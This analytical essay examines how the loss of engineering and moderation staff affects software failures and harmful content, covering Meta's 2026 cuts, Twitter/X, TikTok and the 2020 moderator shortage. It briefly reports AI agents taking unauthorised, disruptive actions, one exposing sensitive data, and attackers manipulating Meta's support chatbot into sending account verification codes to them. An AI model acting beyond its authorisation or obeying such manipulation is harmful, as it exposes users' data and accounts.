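The forgetting model treats an organisation's knowledge as a single stock. Software researchers can estimate it file by file. Thomas Fritz, Gail Murphy and colleagues asked programmers how well they knew particular pieces of code, and fitted a formula to the answers:

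authorship score = 3.293 + 1.098 × created + 0.164 × own changes − 0.321 × ln(1 + others' changes)

"Created" is 1 for the person who started the file and 0 for everyone else, and ln is the natural logarithm. A programmer's score rises with each change they make and falls, more and more slowly, as other people alter the file. In an invented example, three people have worked on one file:

| | Created it | Own changes | Others' changes | Score | Share of top score |
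|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | 10 | 21 | 5.04 | 87% |
| Ben | No | 20 | 11 | 5.78 | 100% |
| Cal | No | 1 | 30 | 2.35 | 41% |

Guilherme Avelino and colleagues used this score in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). They counted a person as an author of a file if that person's score was more than about 75 percent of the file's top score, so Ann and Ben qualify and Cal doesn't. If Ann and Ben both leave, the file has no author.

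A project's truck factor is the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project stalls. Avelino and colleagues estimated it by counting how many developers they had to remove, starting with those who had authored the most files, before more than half of the files had no author left. Of 133 popular open-source projects, 65 percent had a truck factor of one or two.

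An open source project can survive the loss of all its key developers. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 projects and found 315 that had lost all of theirs. New developers took over 128 of these, or 41 percent. The departures didn't necessarily cause all the other projects to fail, since volunteers also leave projects that are already dying. A company can do better if it chooses to pay someone to take over.

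Much of what engineers know about code doesn't appear in commit logs. For example, someone who reviewed every change to a file may understand it well but get no credit in an authorship score. AI coding tools create the opposite error, because engineers can now get credit for code that an agent wrote and they barely read. Authorship scores from 2026 therefore probably overstate how much the remaining staff know.

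### Windows Vista

The best-known study of organisation and software failures is *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008) by Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili. They tried to predict which of about 3,400 components in Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system, totalling more than 50 million lines of code, would be failure-prone after release.

They used eight measures of the organisation behind each component. One was the number of engineers who had worked on the component and had left Microsoft by the release date. Others included the number of engineers who had ever worked on it, how often they edited it, and how widely the work was spread across the company. The researchers fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the components, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with different random splits. They did the same with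 more traditional measures of the code:

| Model based on | Flagged components that were failure-prone | Failure-prone components that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86% | 84% |
| Amount of recent change to the code | 79% | 80% |
| Complexity of the code | 79% | 66% |
| Dependencies between components | 74% | 70% |
| Share of code that tests exercised | 84% | 54% |
| Bugs found before release | 74% | 63% |

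The organisational model did best on both measures. Information about who had worked on a component, alone, predicted its failures better than the complexity of its code did.

This is weaker evidence about departures than it appears. The 86 and 84 percent are for all eight measures combined, and the count of leavers may have contributed little. That count also rises with the number of people who ever worked on a component. If a tenth of the engineers leave each component, one that 200 engineers worked on loses 20 people, while one that 10 engineers worked on loses one. The first component may well fail more often because 200 people were changing it.

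The Vista study's predictions are enough to help a manager decide where to test. But the study can't establish what effects departures cause, which a manager needs to know when deciding whether to lay off engineers.

### Avaya and Chrome

In *Organizational Volatility and its Effects on Software Defects* (2010), Audris Mockus modelled the probability that customers would report a defect in a large software project at Avaya, a maker of business telephone systems. Customer-reported defects were more likely in code whose developers had recently been through an organisational change, and recent departures were also associated with more defects. The model controlled for characteristics of the code, the changes made to it and the developers, so it came closer to isolating the effect of departures than the simple count of leavers at Microsoft.

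Using customers' reports was a good choice because a smaller engineering team may find fewer bugs in its own product, but customers will still notice when their phones stop working. The main doubt is whether the departures caused the defects, since good engineers may leave a product when they see it is in trouble. The evidence also comes from only one company, Avaya.

*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault et al., 2015) examined five projects and linked lower quality to greater activity by newcomers rather than to departures. If newcomers are the cause, a firm that lays off engineers without hiring replacements might avoid some of the damage, though the engineers reassigned to maintain the leavers' code may know it no better than new hires would.

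In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Peter Rigby and colleagues estimated how many files in Google's Chrome browser and a project at Avaya were normally abandoned because their developers had left, and how much higher that number could go. They adapted a method that banks use to estimate how much money they could lose in a bad month.

The worst historical losses were more than three times the expected loss, and simulations based on past departures produced losses more than five times the expected level. In a project where departures usually leave 100 files abandoned in a given period, a bad period could therefore leave more than 500 abandoned. Average turnover is a poor guide to the risk because a few people know much of the code, and the loss depends heavily on whether they leave.

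Rigby and colleagues also found that simple truck-factor estimates exaggerate the danger because they are based on the most knowledgeable people all leaving at once. That is unlikely with ordinary resignations, but more likely in a layoff that targets the highest salaries or when another department gets to pick the best engineers.

The researchers could name the right successor for a departing developer 34 to 48 percent of the time by looking at whose work overlapped, and having successors cut the expected loss of knowledge by up to 15 percent. The study didn't count the defects or outages that followed.

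### Meta's layoffs and transfers in 2026

Meta lost engineers from many teams in 2026 while its use of AI was growing fast. Katie Paul of Reuters described the plan behind these losses in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). In January, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers devised Project OT (Organisation Transformation), in which AI would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees and smaller teams would supervise it. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent in two waves, in May and November.

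Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10 percent of its staff, on May 20 and moved another 7,000 into AI roles the same week, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg had stopped planning for the November wave the night before the layoffs.

Some teams may have lost more people to the transfers than to the layoffs. Gergely Orosz, who writes the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, reported in June 2026 that managers had begun moving engineers in late April to write and grade training tasks for AI models. Engineers in several infrastructure groups told him that 30 to 50 percent of their team had gone, sometimes including the best people. TechSpot reported smaller losses of up to 30 percent of headcount in some engineering units by the end of May, from transfers and layoffs combined.

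A later issue of the newsletter, *The Pulse* (2026), describes teams at Meta that lost critical knowledge when their key engineers moved to AI training. A count of departures like the one at Microsoft would not include these engineers, because they still worked for Meta. Their old colleagues could presumably still ask them questions, which is harder after a layoff.

### What the incident figures measure

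Reuters also obtained some of Meta's internal figures. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, sets out where they came from:

| Measure | Change from a year earlier | Internal source |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | Post by the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, in early June |
| New or improved features that reached users | +36% | The same post |
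| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | Other posts, undated |
| Time staff spent resolving those incidents | +70% | Other posts, undated |

Whether Meta became less safe depends on what incidents are measured against. Major incidents fell by 56 percent per code change (1.40 ÷ 3.20 = 0.44) but rose by 3 percent per feature that reached users (1.40 ÷ 1.36 = 1.03).

The number of code changes is a bad denominator. Managers were going to consider engineers' use of AI in performance reviews, and Orosz reports that engineers responded by using AI tools just to raise their numbers. Unneeded code changes would lower the incident rate per change without making anything safer. The number of features is a better denominator for measuring how many incidents came with each improvement. Users have more reason to care about the 40 percent, because every outage affects them however many features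 Meta ships.

Each incident also took about 21 percent more staff time (1.70 ÷ 1.40 = 1.21). Slower repairs are an expected early sign of lost knowledge, but larger failures or unfamiliar AI-written code could also have caused them. Meta's engineers, however, reported at @Scale (2026), the company's engineering conference, that AI agents had cut the time from detecting an incident to containing it by 60 percent. Both figures could be correct if the agents handled only some incidents, or if most of the staff time went into repairs after containment.

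### Before or after the layoffs

The trouble started before May 20, so the layoffs in May can't have caused the earliest problems. According to TechSpot, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" in March and linked them to the growth in AI-generated code. In April, an internal post warned that poorly supervised agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes a March incident in which an agent acted without authorisation and exposed sensitive data.

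The timing of the 40 percent rise is less certain, because the posts that report it have no known date and may cover several months. If they compared January to June 2026 with the same months of 2025, only 42 of the 181 days came after the layoffs began on May 20. If incidents had stayed at the previous year's level until then, they would have had to average 2.7 times that level afterward to produce a 40 percent rise overall, or six times if the count stopped at the end of May. The layoffs alone are therefore an unlikely explanation, although they could have added to a rise that was already under way.

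The transfers began about a month earlier and could explain somewhat more, but they too came after the March warnings. Fear is harder to rule out, because employees had heard in March that large layoffs were possible.

Meta declined to comment on the incident figures. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, it did confirm Project OT, which it called a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work. Meta said that the 60 percent cuts were the most drastic scenarios for some teams, that several major units were excluded, and that it never meant to cut its whole workforce by that much. These statements do not establish what caused the incidents.

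### AI-written code and unsupervised agents

Tina (2026), in *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工*, blames the agents for the 40 percent rise in incidents, but the evidence is only a warning about agents and a separate count of incidents. Attributing the rise to agents would require knowing how many of the extra incidents they started.

AI is nevertheless a strong rival explanation. More changes create more chances to break something and leave reviewers less time for each one. Google's DORA research group surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) and found that greater use of AI was associated with less stable software releases. This is a correlation, but the respondents came from many firms, most of which were presumably not going through anything like Project OT.

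AI use grew similarly at other companies. Amazon reportedly held a mandatory meeting about AI-related incidents in March 2026 (Rogelberg, *'Proceed with caution'*, 2026), but it had also been laying off corporate staff, so it isn't a clean comparison. Spotify more than doubled its monthly code changes with AI and then reviewed its safeguards, including testing, monitoring and the ability to undo bad changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If Spotify's incidents stayed level while its code changes doubled, that would suggest that a firm can handle the extra code without more incidents when enough people maintain the safeguards.

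The two explanations also overlap. Meta wanted smaller teams because it expected agents to do more of the work, and Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had not improved as fast as the company expected, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*. An engineer who knows a system well can spot a bad change made by an agent. If the same reorganisation brings in more agents and removes that engineer, the resulting outage has two causes, and assigning a percentage to each makes little sense.

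### The Instagram account takeovers

The attack on Instagram at the end of May probably involved both. Attackers told Meta's AI support chatbot that someone had hacked an account and asked it to send the verification code to their own email address. The chatbot apparently never checked whether the address belonged to the account's owner. Attackers took over thousands of accounts this way, including a dormant one from the Obama White House.

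Orosz dates the attack to May 30, ten days after the layoffs. People at Meta told him that Instagram's trust and safety team had lost about half its staff to transfers and layoffs, including some of its most senior members. He thought the change that introduced the vulnerability looked like code written by AI and reviewed only by another AI. The team would normally have watched for security breaches, but Meta seems to have learned of this one from users' posts on social media. If this account is right, losing safety staff made the attack harder to detect, even if a full team might not have prevented it.

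The evidence is weak, because it rests on unnamed insiders and Meta had published no post-mortem when Orosz wrote. The chatbot also launched in March, before the cuts, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*, so the flaw may have existed while the team was still at full strength. If a later change introduced it, the cuts are more likely to have contributed. Meta could settle this with its version-control log, which would show when the faulty code was added and who, if anyone, reviewed it.

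Meta's layoffs may also allow a better test. Orosz heard that several infrastructure and security teams in Britain, where employers must consult staff before large layoffs, learned at the end of the consultation that they would lose nobody to the layoffs. If those teams used the same AI tools as their American colleagues, a difference-in-differences comparison of incidents in the systems each group runs would remove much of the effect of AI. The comparison would still be misleading if Meta spared the British teams because their systems were already the most fragile.

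## Content moderation with fewer human reviewers

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent most of their content reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Many were contractors who could not do the work from home, partly because it involved users' private data. For several months, software made many of the decisions reviewers had made. Neither company had planned to shrink its review teams, so financial trouble can't explain what happened next, as it might after a layoff.

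### When the reviewers went home

These totals come from the companies' enforcement reports for 2020. Facebook, which also runs Instagram, "acts on" a post by removing it or covering it with a warning.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos that YouTube removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 7.9 million |
| Instagram posts on suicide or self-injury that Facebook acted on | 1.3 million | 280,000 | 1.3 million |
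| Instagram posts with child nudity or sexual exploitation that Facebook acted on | 1.0 million | 480,000 | 1.0 million |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled because it let software take down videos that a person would normally have checked first. The company said it accepted more mistakes to miss fewer harmful videos. Uploaders appealed against about 166,000 removals in the first quarter and 325,000 in the second, just under 3 percent of removals each time. YouTube reinstated 41,000 videos in the first quarter and 161,000 in the second, so the success rate of appeals doubled from 25 to 50 percent. If the appealed removals were equally representative of all removals in both quarters, the share of removals that were wrong also doubled, and the number of wrong removals nearly quadrupled.

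On Instagram, by contrast, Facebook acted on almost 80 percent fewer posts about suicide and self-injury, which it blamed on the shortage of reviewers. Software has trouble telling a post that encourages self-harm from one that describes recovery, and Facebook evidently didn't trust it to decide. The number of posts Facebook acted on recovered as reviewers returned. About a million posts that it would normally have acted on probably stayed up. Lockdowns roughly coincided with the shortage and may have changed what people posted, but they are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

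A platform short of reviewers has to decide, for each kind of content, whether to remove doubtful posts or leave them up, so the number of removals can rise or fall after a staffing cut. The number also depends on the software. Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million in the same quarter, which the company attributed to better detection in several languages. In the week the reviewers left, Facebook also blocked many legitimate news articles about the coronavirus, but it said the cause was a bug in a spam filter, unrelated to staffing.

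The best evidence on harm is missing because collecting it depended on the same reviewers. Facebook normally estimates the prevalence of harmful content by having people label samples of what users see. In spring 2020 it assigned its remaining reviewers to removing harmful posts, so it couldn't calculate prevalence for nudity or graphic violence. It often couldn't offer appeals either, so appeals fell sharply even though mistakes were probably becoming more common.

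### Hate speech that stayed up on Twitter

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful material a fully staffed platform misses, which the 2020 figures don't show. They used an archive of every public tweet posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, and drew a sample of 540,000 covering eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. They chose some tweets at random and others in proportion to the likes, replies and shares each had received in its first ten minutes.

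Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's rules. In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets (about 0.29 percent) were hateful. In February 2023, five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

Only 20.4 percent of the hateful tweets were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6 percent of all the hateful tweets. The other 11.8 percent were deleted individually, and the data don't show whether Twitter or the user deleted them, so Twitter removed between 8.6 and 20.4 percent. It had suspended 8.4 percent of the users who posted a hateful tweet and 8.2 percent of other users.

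Twitter was much better at removing scams and adult content than hate speech. After five months, 56 percent of scam tweets and 50 percent of tweets with adult content were gone. Many of these tweets come from automated accounts, which are easier to catch, but adjusting for signs of automation reduced the difference by only about a quarter. The low removal rate for hate speech therefore probably reflected Twitter's priorities as well as its capacity.

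The five months include Twitter's sale in October 2022 and the staff cuts that followed. Tonneau and colleagues think the old team was responsible for most of what they observed, because it stayed for about a month and platforms usually remove posts early. If they are right, these figures describe the platform before a cut and can be used to estimate the most harm the cut could do through missed removals. If a team removes at most a fifth of hateful tweets, losing that team can't increase the number that stay up by more than about 26 percent. The number could grow further if people post more hate once they hear that nobody is checking.

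### Why software needs reviewers for rare violations

Suppose software catches 90 percent of hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the rest. Of 100,000 tweets, about 290 are hateful. The software would flag 261 of those, along with 1,994 tweets that aren't hateful. If the platform removed everything the software flagged, 88 percent of the removals would be mistakes.

Real detection systems have the same problem. Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used specialised public models and GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. None could catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging a great many innocent ones. Much of what the specialised models scored as most hateful was only rude, and some of it quoted hate speech to criticise it. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a short prompt and each tweet without the surrounding conversation. Newer models with more context could do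 considerably better, so the result is weaker evidence about what platforms can do in late 2026.

The specialised models were much better at ranking tweets. Half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent of tweets that the models scored highest. A reviewer who starts with the highest-scoring tweets will find far more hateful ones than a reviewer who picks tweets at random.

### What halving or doubling the reviewers would do

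Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a platform on which software ranks the tweets and people review as many as they can. The share that people review is:

share reviewed = (moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day) / (reviewers per tweet × tweets per day)

The main version of the calculation assumes that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators review each tweet. That works out to about 267 tweets a day per moderator. In a language with 10 million tweets a day, 1,000 moderators would review 2.7 percent of them.

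The ranking combines how hateful a tweet looks with how much engagement it has already attracted. Engagement matters because a few hateful tweets get most of it. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, while 11 percent accounted for 80 percent of the total.

With the staff that Twitter reported for August to October 2023, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5 percent of engagement with hateful tweets, the study's measure of exposure, across six languages. English, French and German had substantial protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese had almost none. Preventing 80 percent in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators.

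The staffing curve flattens as reviewers increase, because each additional reviewer gets less promising tweets than the last. Halving the reviewers should therefore lose no more than half of the protection, and doubling them should no more than double it. A rougher estimate comes from an earlier paper on the same day of tweets, *HateDay* (2024). In most languages, reviewing 1 percent of tweets caught 20 to 40 percent of the hateful ones, and reviewing 10 percent caught 70 to 90 percent. Going from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second means that every doubling in reviews catches about 34 percent more. Applying that to exposure gives:

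| Reviewers | Exposure prevented | Possible range | Remaining exposure compared with reported staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | About 18% | 12% to 24.5% | About 8% more, at most 16% more |
| As reported | 24.5% | | |
| Double | About 33% | 24.5% to 49% | About 11% less, at most 32% less |

These estimates are rough because *HateDay* counted hateful tweets but did not measure how many people engaged with them. But even in the table's worst case, losing half the reviewers would raise exposure to hate speech by only a sixth.

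The average hides large differences between languages. If Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese had no protection, English, French and German must have averaged 49 percent. Halving the number of reviewers could then raise exposure by as much as 48 percent in English, French and German, but would not change it in the other three languages.

Some of the simulation's assumptions understate how useful reviewers are. It assigns three reviewers to each tweet, but platforms often use one per post. With one reviewer per tweet, the simulation needs only 7,222 moderators to prevent 80 percent of exposure. Platforms also have private detection models and user reports. The staffing figures date from after Twitter's layoffs, and the researchers assumed that 31 percent of moderators worked on hate speech, based on X's 2024 figures.

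Other assumptions are generous. The simulated reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see and act before it spreads further, whereas the study's trained labellers agreed with one another only moderately well. The simulation also covers only text from a single day and treats engagement in the first ten minutes as a guide to what happens later. It assumes that the platform sends reviewers to the tweets where they would prevent the most exposure, but Twitter's actual removals showed no sign of this. A platform that started prioritising tweets this way could lose some reviewers and still protect users better than before.

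### TikTok's cuts in Europe and Asia

TikTok has cut reviewers one office at a time. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that the company dismissed 300 moderators in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany in 2025, followed by 300 in London that August. On July 1, 2026, it announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40 percent of its staff there. Most of the cuts would be in trust and safety. The Dublin office handles Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. A union said the staff at risk included people who write the rules, people who know particular languages and countries, and specialists in child abuse and extremism.

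The same round of cuts reached Asia. According to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026), TikTok cut trust and safety staff in Singapore but would not say how many, and dismissed employees in Malaysia described their experiences online. Another 450 people lost their jobs in Indonesia, but they worked on shopping technology. The newspaper also cites a Bloomberg report of about 300 job cuts in Dublin, less than half of Israel's figure. Nobody can estimate the effect per reviewer lost until this difference is explained.

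TikTok told the Straits Times that it was reorganising and would centralise some of its workforce in key hubs. Israel reports that some of the work is moving to cheaper countries. If so, the loss of review capacity is smaller than the job cuts in Dublin or Berlin suggest, although the new reviewers may know less about local slang and politics.

The company also argues that software already does most of the moderation. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them through automated detection. The remaining 3 percent is up to 5.6 million videos. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that people catch what the software misses, and mentioned child sexual exploitation, terrorism and self-harm. If the videos that software misses are unusually harmful,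 cutting moderators could do more damage than the 3 percent figure suggests.

The 97 percent is a share of removed videos, so it excludes harmful videos that stayed up. If TikTok dismissed all its moderators, the figure would rise to 100 percent, even if users saw far more abuse.

In July 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect children adequately from bullying and predators. The Irish cuts can't be the cause, because the Commission must have collected most of its evidence before them. The 2025 cuts might have contributed, but the accusation alone doesn't show that the problem got worse after them.

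### Meta automates its risk reviews

Meta automated much of its product risk review before it replaced large numbers of content reviewers. Risk reviews look for ways a new feature could harm users, for example by exposing private data or helping adults contact children. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. Previously, a product team generally needed approval from human reviewers to launch. Under the new system, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from software, along with any requirements. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated problems. That October, it laid off some of its risk staff.

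The new system could catch more problems if it applies the rules consistently and leaves experts more time for difficult cases. But it depends on answers from the product team, which wants to launch. A human reviewer can also ask about dangers the team hasn't thought of, which the questionnaire may not cover.

Meta has not published the figures that would show which effect is larger. The most useful figures would be the share of launches that each system changed or delayed, and the number of serious problems found after launch. Meta could also have both the software and human reviewers assess some past proposals, then compare which of the later problems each had flagged.

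### Meta automates content review

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its content rules "over the next few years". The *Financial Times* reported in June that the company had sped up its plans. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, AI was already doing half of the review work, and people had previously done that half. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

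The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta aims to have AI do more than 90 percent of the review for particular content formats. Some headlines overstate this as a plan to replace 90 percent of its review staff. The target refers to the amount of review, so the number of staff could fall by less. If software handles 90 percent of the posts in a format and the rest take three times as long to review, Meta still needs 30 percent of the reviewers for that format.

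Employees described "skeleton teams" to the *Guardian* in November 2026, but news outlets disagree about how small these teams are. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says layoffs cut some of them by half or two-thirds, while Harrison Dupré says some have only two-thirds or half of their former staff. A team of 30 would have 10 people left if it lost two-thirds, and 20 if it kept two-thirds. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

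If Meta is right that its AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than reviewers and finds 10 percent more violations, the software is better on both kinds of error that increased in 2020. But both figures are averages, and an invented example shows how much they could hide. Suppose that 95 percent of decisions are in widely spoken languages and 5 percent are in smaller ones:

| | Human error rate | AI error rate |
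|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 10% | 8% |
| Smaller languages | 10% | 22% |
| Average | 10% | 8.7% |

The average error rate falls by 13 percent, but errors in the smaller languages more than double, and employees who handle complaints in those languages would be right to call this a disaster.

Software with a lower error rate than human reviewers can also make more mistakes in total if it makes more decisions. If it handles twice as many posts, with 13 percent fewer mistakes per post, total mistakes rise by 74 percent. Even if the software makes fewer mistakes, they could last longer, and a test that compares it with reviewers one decision at a time leaves out what happens after a mistake. Appeals at Meta usually go to human reviewers, and employees said it had become much harder for users to reach somebody who could help.

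Meta had made a larger claim in August, when it said its wrong review decisions had fallen by more than 60 percent, according to the Indian news outlet Punjabi Jagran (2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 60 percent may compare Meta with its own past, while the 13 percent compares software with people. But neither figure means much without a definition of a mistake.

The outside evidence is no clearer. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Meta introduced its new AI in March and made mass layoffs in May, so the software had more time than the layoffs to affect that total. The group counts only the takedowns it hears about, so some of the increase may have come from the group becoming better known. Some of the accounts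 may also have broken Meta's rules.

### How outsiders could check

The most direct way to test Meta's 13 percent figure would be to give the same random sample of posts to the AI and to human reviewers, then have independent experts who know the language judge each post without seeing either decision. The sample would have to include posts that neither the software nor users had flagged, or it would miss the violations that everyone overlooked. If human reviewers are wrong 10 percent of the time, reliably detecting a 13 percent reduction in errors would take about 7,900 decisions each from the AI and the reviewers. Testing languages separately would require that many for each language, though comparing both decisions on the same posts could reduce the number.

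Measuring whether users see more harmful material is harder still, because such material is rare. Tonneau and colleagues found only 58 hateful posts in a random sample of 30,000 English tweets. If they took another sample of that size after a staff cut, they would have to find about 81, or 40 percent more, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. A smaller increase, such as the 8 percent estimated above for halving the number of reviewers, could easily go undetected.

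Researchers can get quicker results by submitting test material themselves. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by the internet rights advocacy group APC, describes a 2024 test in which investigators submitted 22 hateful adverts to Meta in English and four Indian languages. Meta approved 14 of them. The test did not put users at risk, provided that the investigators cancelled the adverts before anyone saw them. Repeating it with similar adverts before and after a staff cut would show whether screening had got worse, without relying on Meta's records. However, 22 adverts are too few to detect anything but a large change, and adverts may go through different checks from ordinary posts.

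The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report twice a year how many people moderate content in each official EU language. They must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. Tonneau and colleagues took Twitter's staffing figures from one of these reports. Researchers could use the same counts to check whether TikTok lost Dutch-speaking reviewers when it closed its Dutch team or hired others elsewhere.

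The published error rates are less useful, because platforms can largely choose how to calculate them. One convenient measure is the share of automated removals that the platform reverses on appeal. Suppose 50,000 out of a million automated removals are wrong, one in ten of the affected users appeals, and the platform reverses every one of those mistakes. The real error rate is 5 percent, but the reported rate is 0.5 percent. If appeals become so slow that half of the users who would have appealed give up, the reported rate falls to 0.25 percent even though the software hasn't improved. This measure also excludes harmful posts that the software left up.

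The law also does not require staffing figures for languages outside the EU. APC cites a consultancy's finding that Facebook had only two people to review content in Sinhala around the time of the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka. Losing one would have halved Sinhala review capacity but barely changed Facebook's worldwide total of reviewers.

The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from large platforms to study risks in the EU. TikTok's cuts would suit such a study because they came at different times in different places. Researchers could request random samples of Dutch and German videos from before and after the 2025 cuts, with view counts, and label any violations without knowing the dates. They could use difference-in-differences to compare any change in the prevalence of violations with the change for languages whose reviewers stayed. They would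 need to check that TikTok had not introduced new software in Dutch and German at the same time.

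## Twitter and X after the 2022 staff cuts

Twitter is probably the best-studied platform to have cut its safety staff. Elon Musk bought it on October 27, 2022, and later renamed it X. Most of its workforce left within about a month of the purchase, through layoffs and resignations. Researchers could still download public tweets cheaply until the following year, so they have data from before and after the cuts. But Musk also softened the penalties for breaking the platform's rules and let thousands of banned users return, and either change could also have made the platform more abusive. Problems that no rule change affected, such as child abuse images and outages, are better evidence of the staff cuts' effects.

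### Which staff left

The most detailed staffing figures come from answers X had to give Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The figures cover the period from the sale to May 2023. The regulator published them in January 2024 and summarised them in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
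| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly by the company | | | −52% |
| Trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region | | | −45% |
| Public policy staff | | | −78% |

The number of trust and safety staff, excluding engineers, fell by 26 percent. Jordan News' *‘Sometimes things break’*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, says the whole company had fewer than 2,000 employees by the end of February 2023, down from 7,500 at the time of the sale. Many of the remaining trust and safety staff must therefore have been contractors. X seems to have lost most of the people who built its safety software but kept most of the people who reviewed posts.

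Those reviewers became slower to respond to user reports. The median response time rose by 20 percent for tweets and by 75 percent for direct messages, and some users waited up to 28 hours. The delays in direct messages matter especially because X relied entirely on user reports to find hateful messages there.

A 20 percent increase in the median response time is small for a loss of about a quarter of the staff. If the reviewers had been working close to capacity, the backlog would have grown without limit. Perhaps they had time to spare, or users filed fewer reports because they no longer expected an answer. The median can also hide the worst delays, since it would not change if the slowest tenth of reports took a month instead of a day.

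These figures come from X itself, and eSafety found that several of the company's answers were incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant when X first sent them. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* also records that X later corrected an answer to a different set of questions. But X had no obvious reason to exaggerate its cuts or delays, so the true figures are unlikely to be much better.

### Hateful posts

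*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) is the longest study of hate speech around the sale. It covers English-language posts from January 2022 to June 9, 2023. The researchers searched for posts containing slurs at random times of day, then discarded the milder ones using Google's Perspective software, which scores text for toxicity. They also discarded sexually explicit posts, many of which used the slurs in non-hateful ways. They read 100 of the remaining posts and judged 91 clearly harmful.

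This left about 3,000 hateful posts, or roughly 40 a week. For comparison, the researchers used 4.7 million posts containing common words such as "thing". They scaled both samples up to estimate weekly totals:

| Weekly average | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Comparison posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
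| Likes per hateful post | 2.4 | 2.7 | +13% |
| Likes per comparison post | 9.3 | 10.0 | +7% |

Measured against the comparison posts, hateful posts became about 38 percent more common (1.49 ÷ 1.08 = 1.38).

It is less clear how much faster likes grew on hateful posts than on comparison posts. Hickey and colleagues report that likes on comparison posts grew by 4 percent in one passage and 24 percent in another, but their weekly totals rose from 64.0 million to 84.6 million, an increase of 32 percent. Depending on which figure is right, likes on hateful posts grew by between 29 and 63 percent relative to likes on comparison posts.

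The weekly totals should be treated as an index of hate speech rather than a count of it. In the random sample that Tonneau and colleagues drew in September 2022, about 1 in 500 English tweets was hateful. At that rate, the 17 million comparison posts alone would have included some 33,000 hateful posts a week, 15 times the estimate for the whole platform. A search for a few explicit slurs misses most hate speech, and the trend it shows would be misleading if people switched to or from those words.

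Other studies disagree about the size of the increase, partly because they cover different periods. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) cites a count of 84 tweets an hour with hateful terms in the week before the sale and 398 an hour just after midnight the day after it closed. The rate soon fell. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) found that people who had posted hate speech posted about four times as much of it immediately after the sale.

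In *X-posing Free Speech*, Arun, Chhatani and colleagues (2024) tried to collect every English tweet containing any of 32 slurs in the month before the sale and the month after. They report a 33 percent increase, but their daily averages rose only 9 percent, from 15,337 tweets to 16,658. Those averages, multiplied by the number of days, match the roughly one million tweets they collected, so 9 percent is probably the better figure for the increase in the total number of these tweets.

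### The increase began before the cuts

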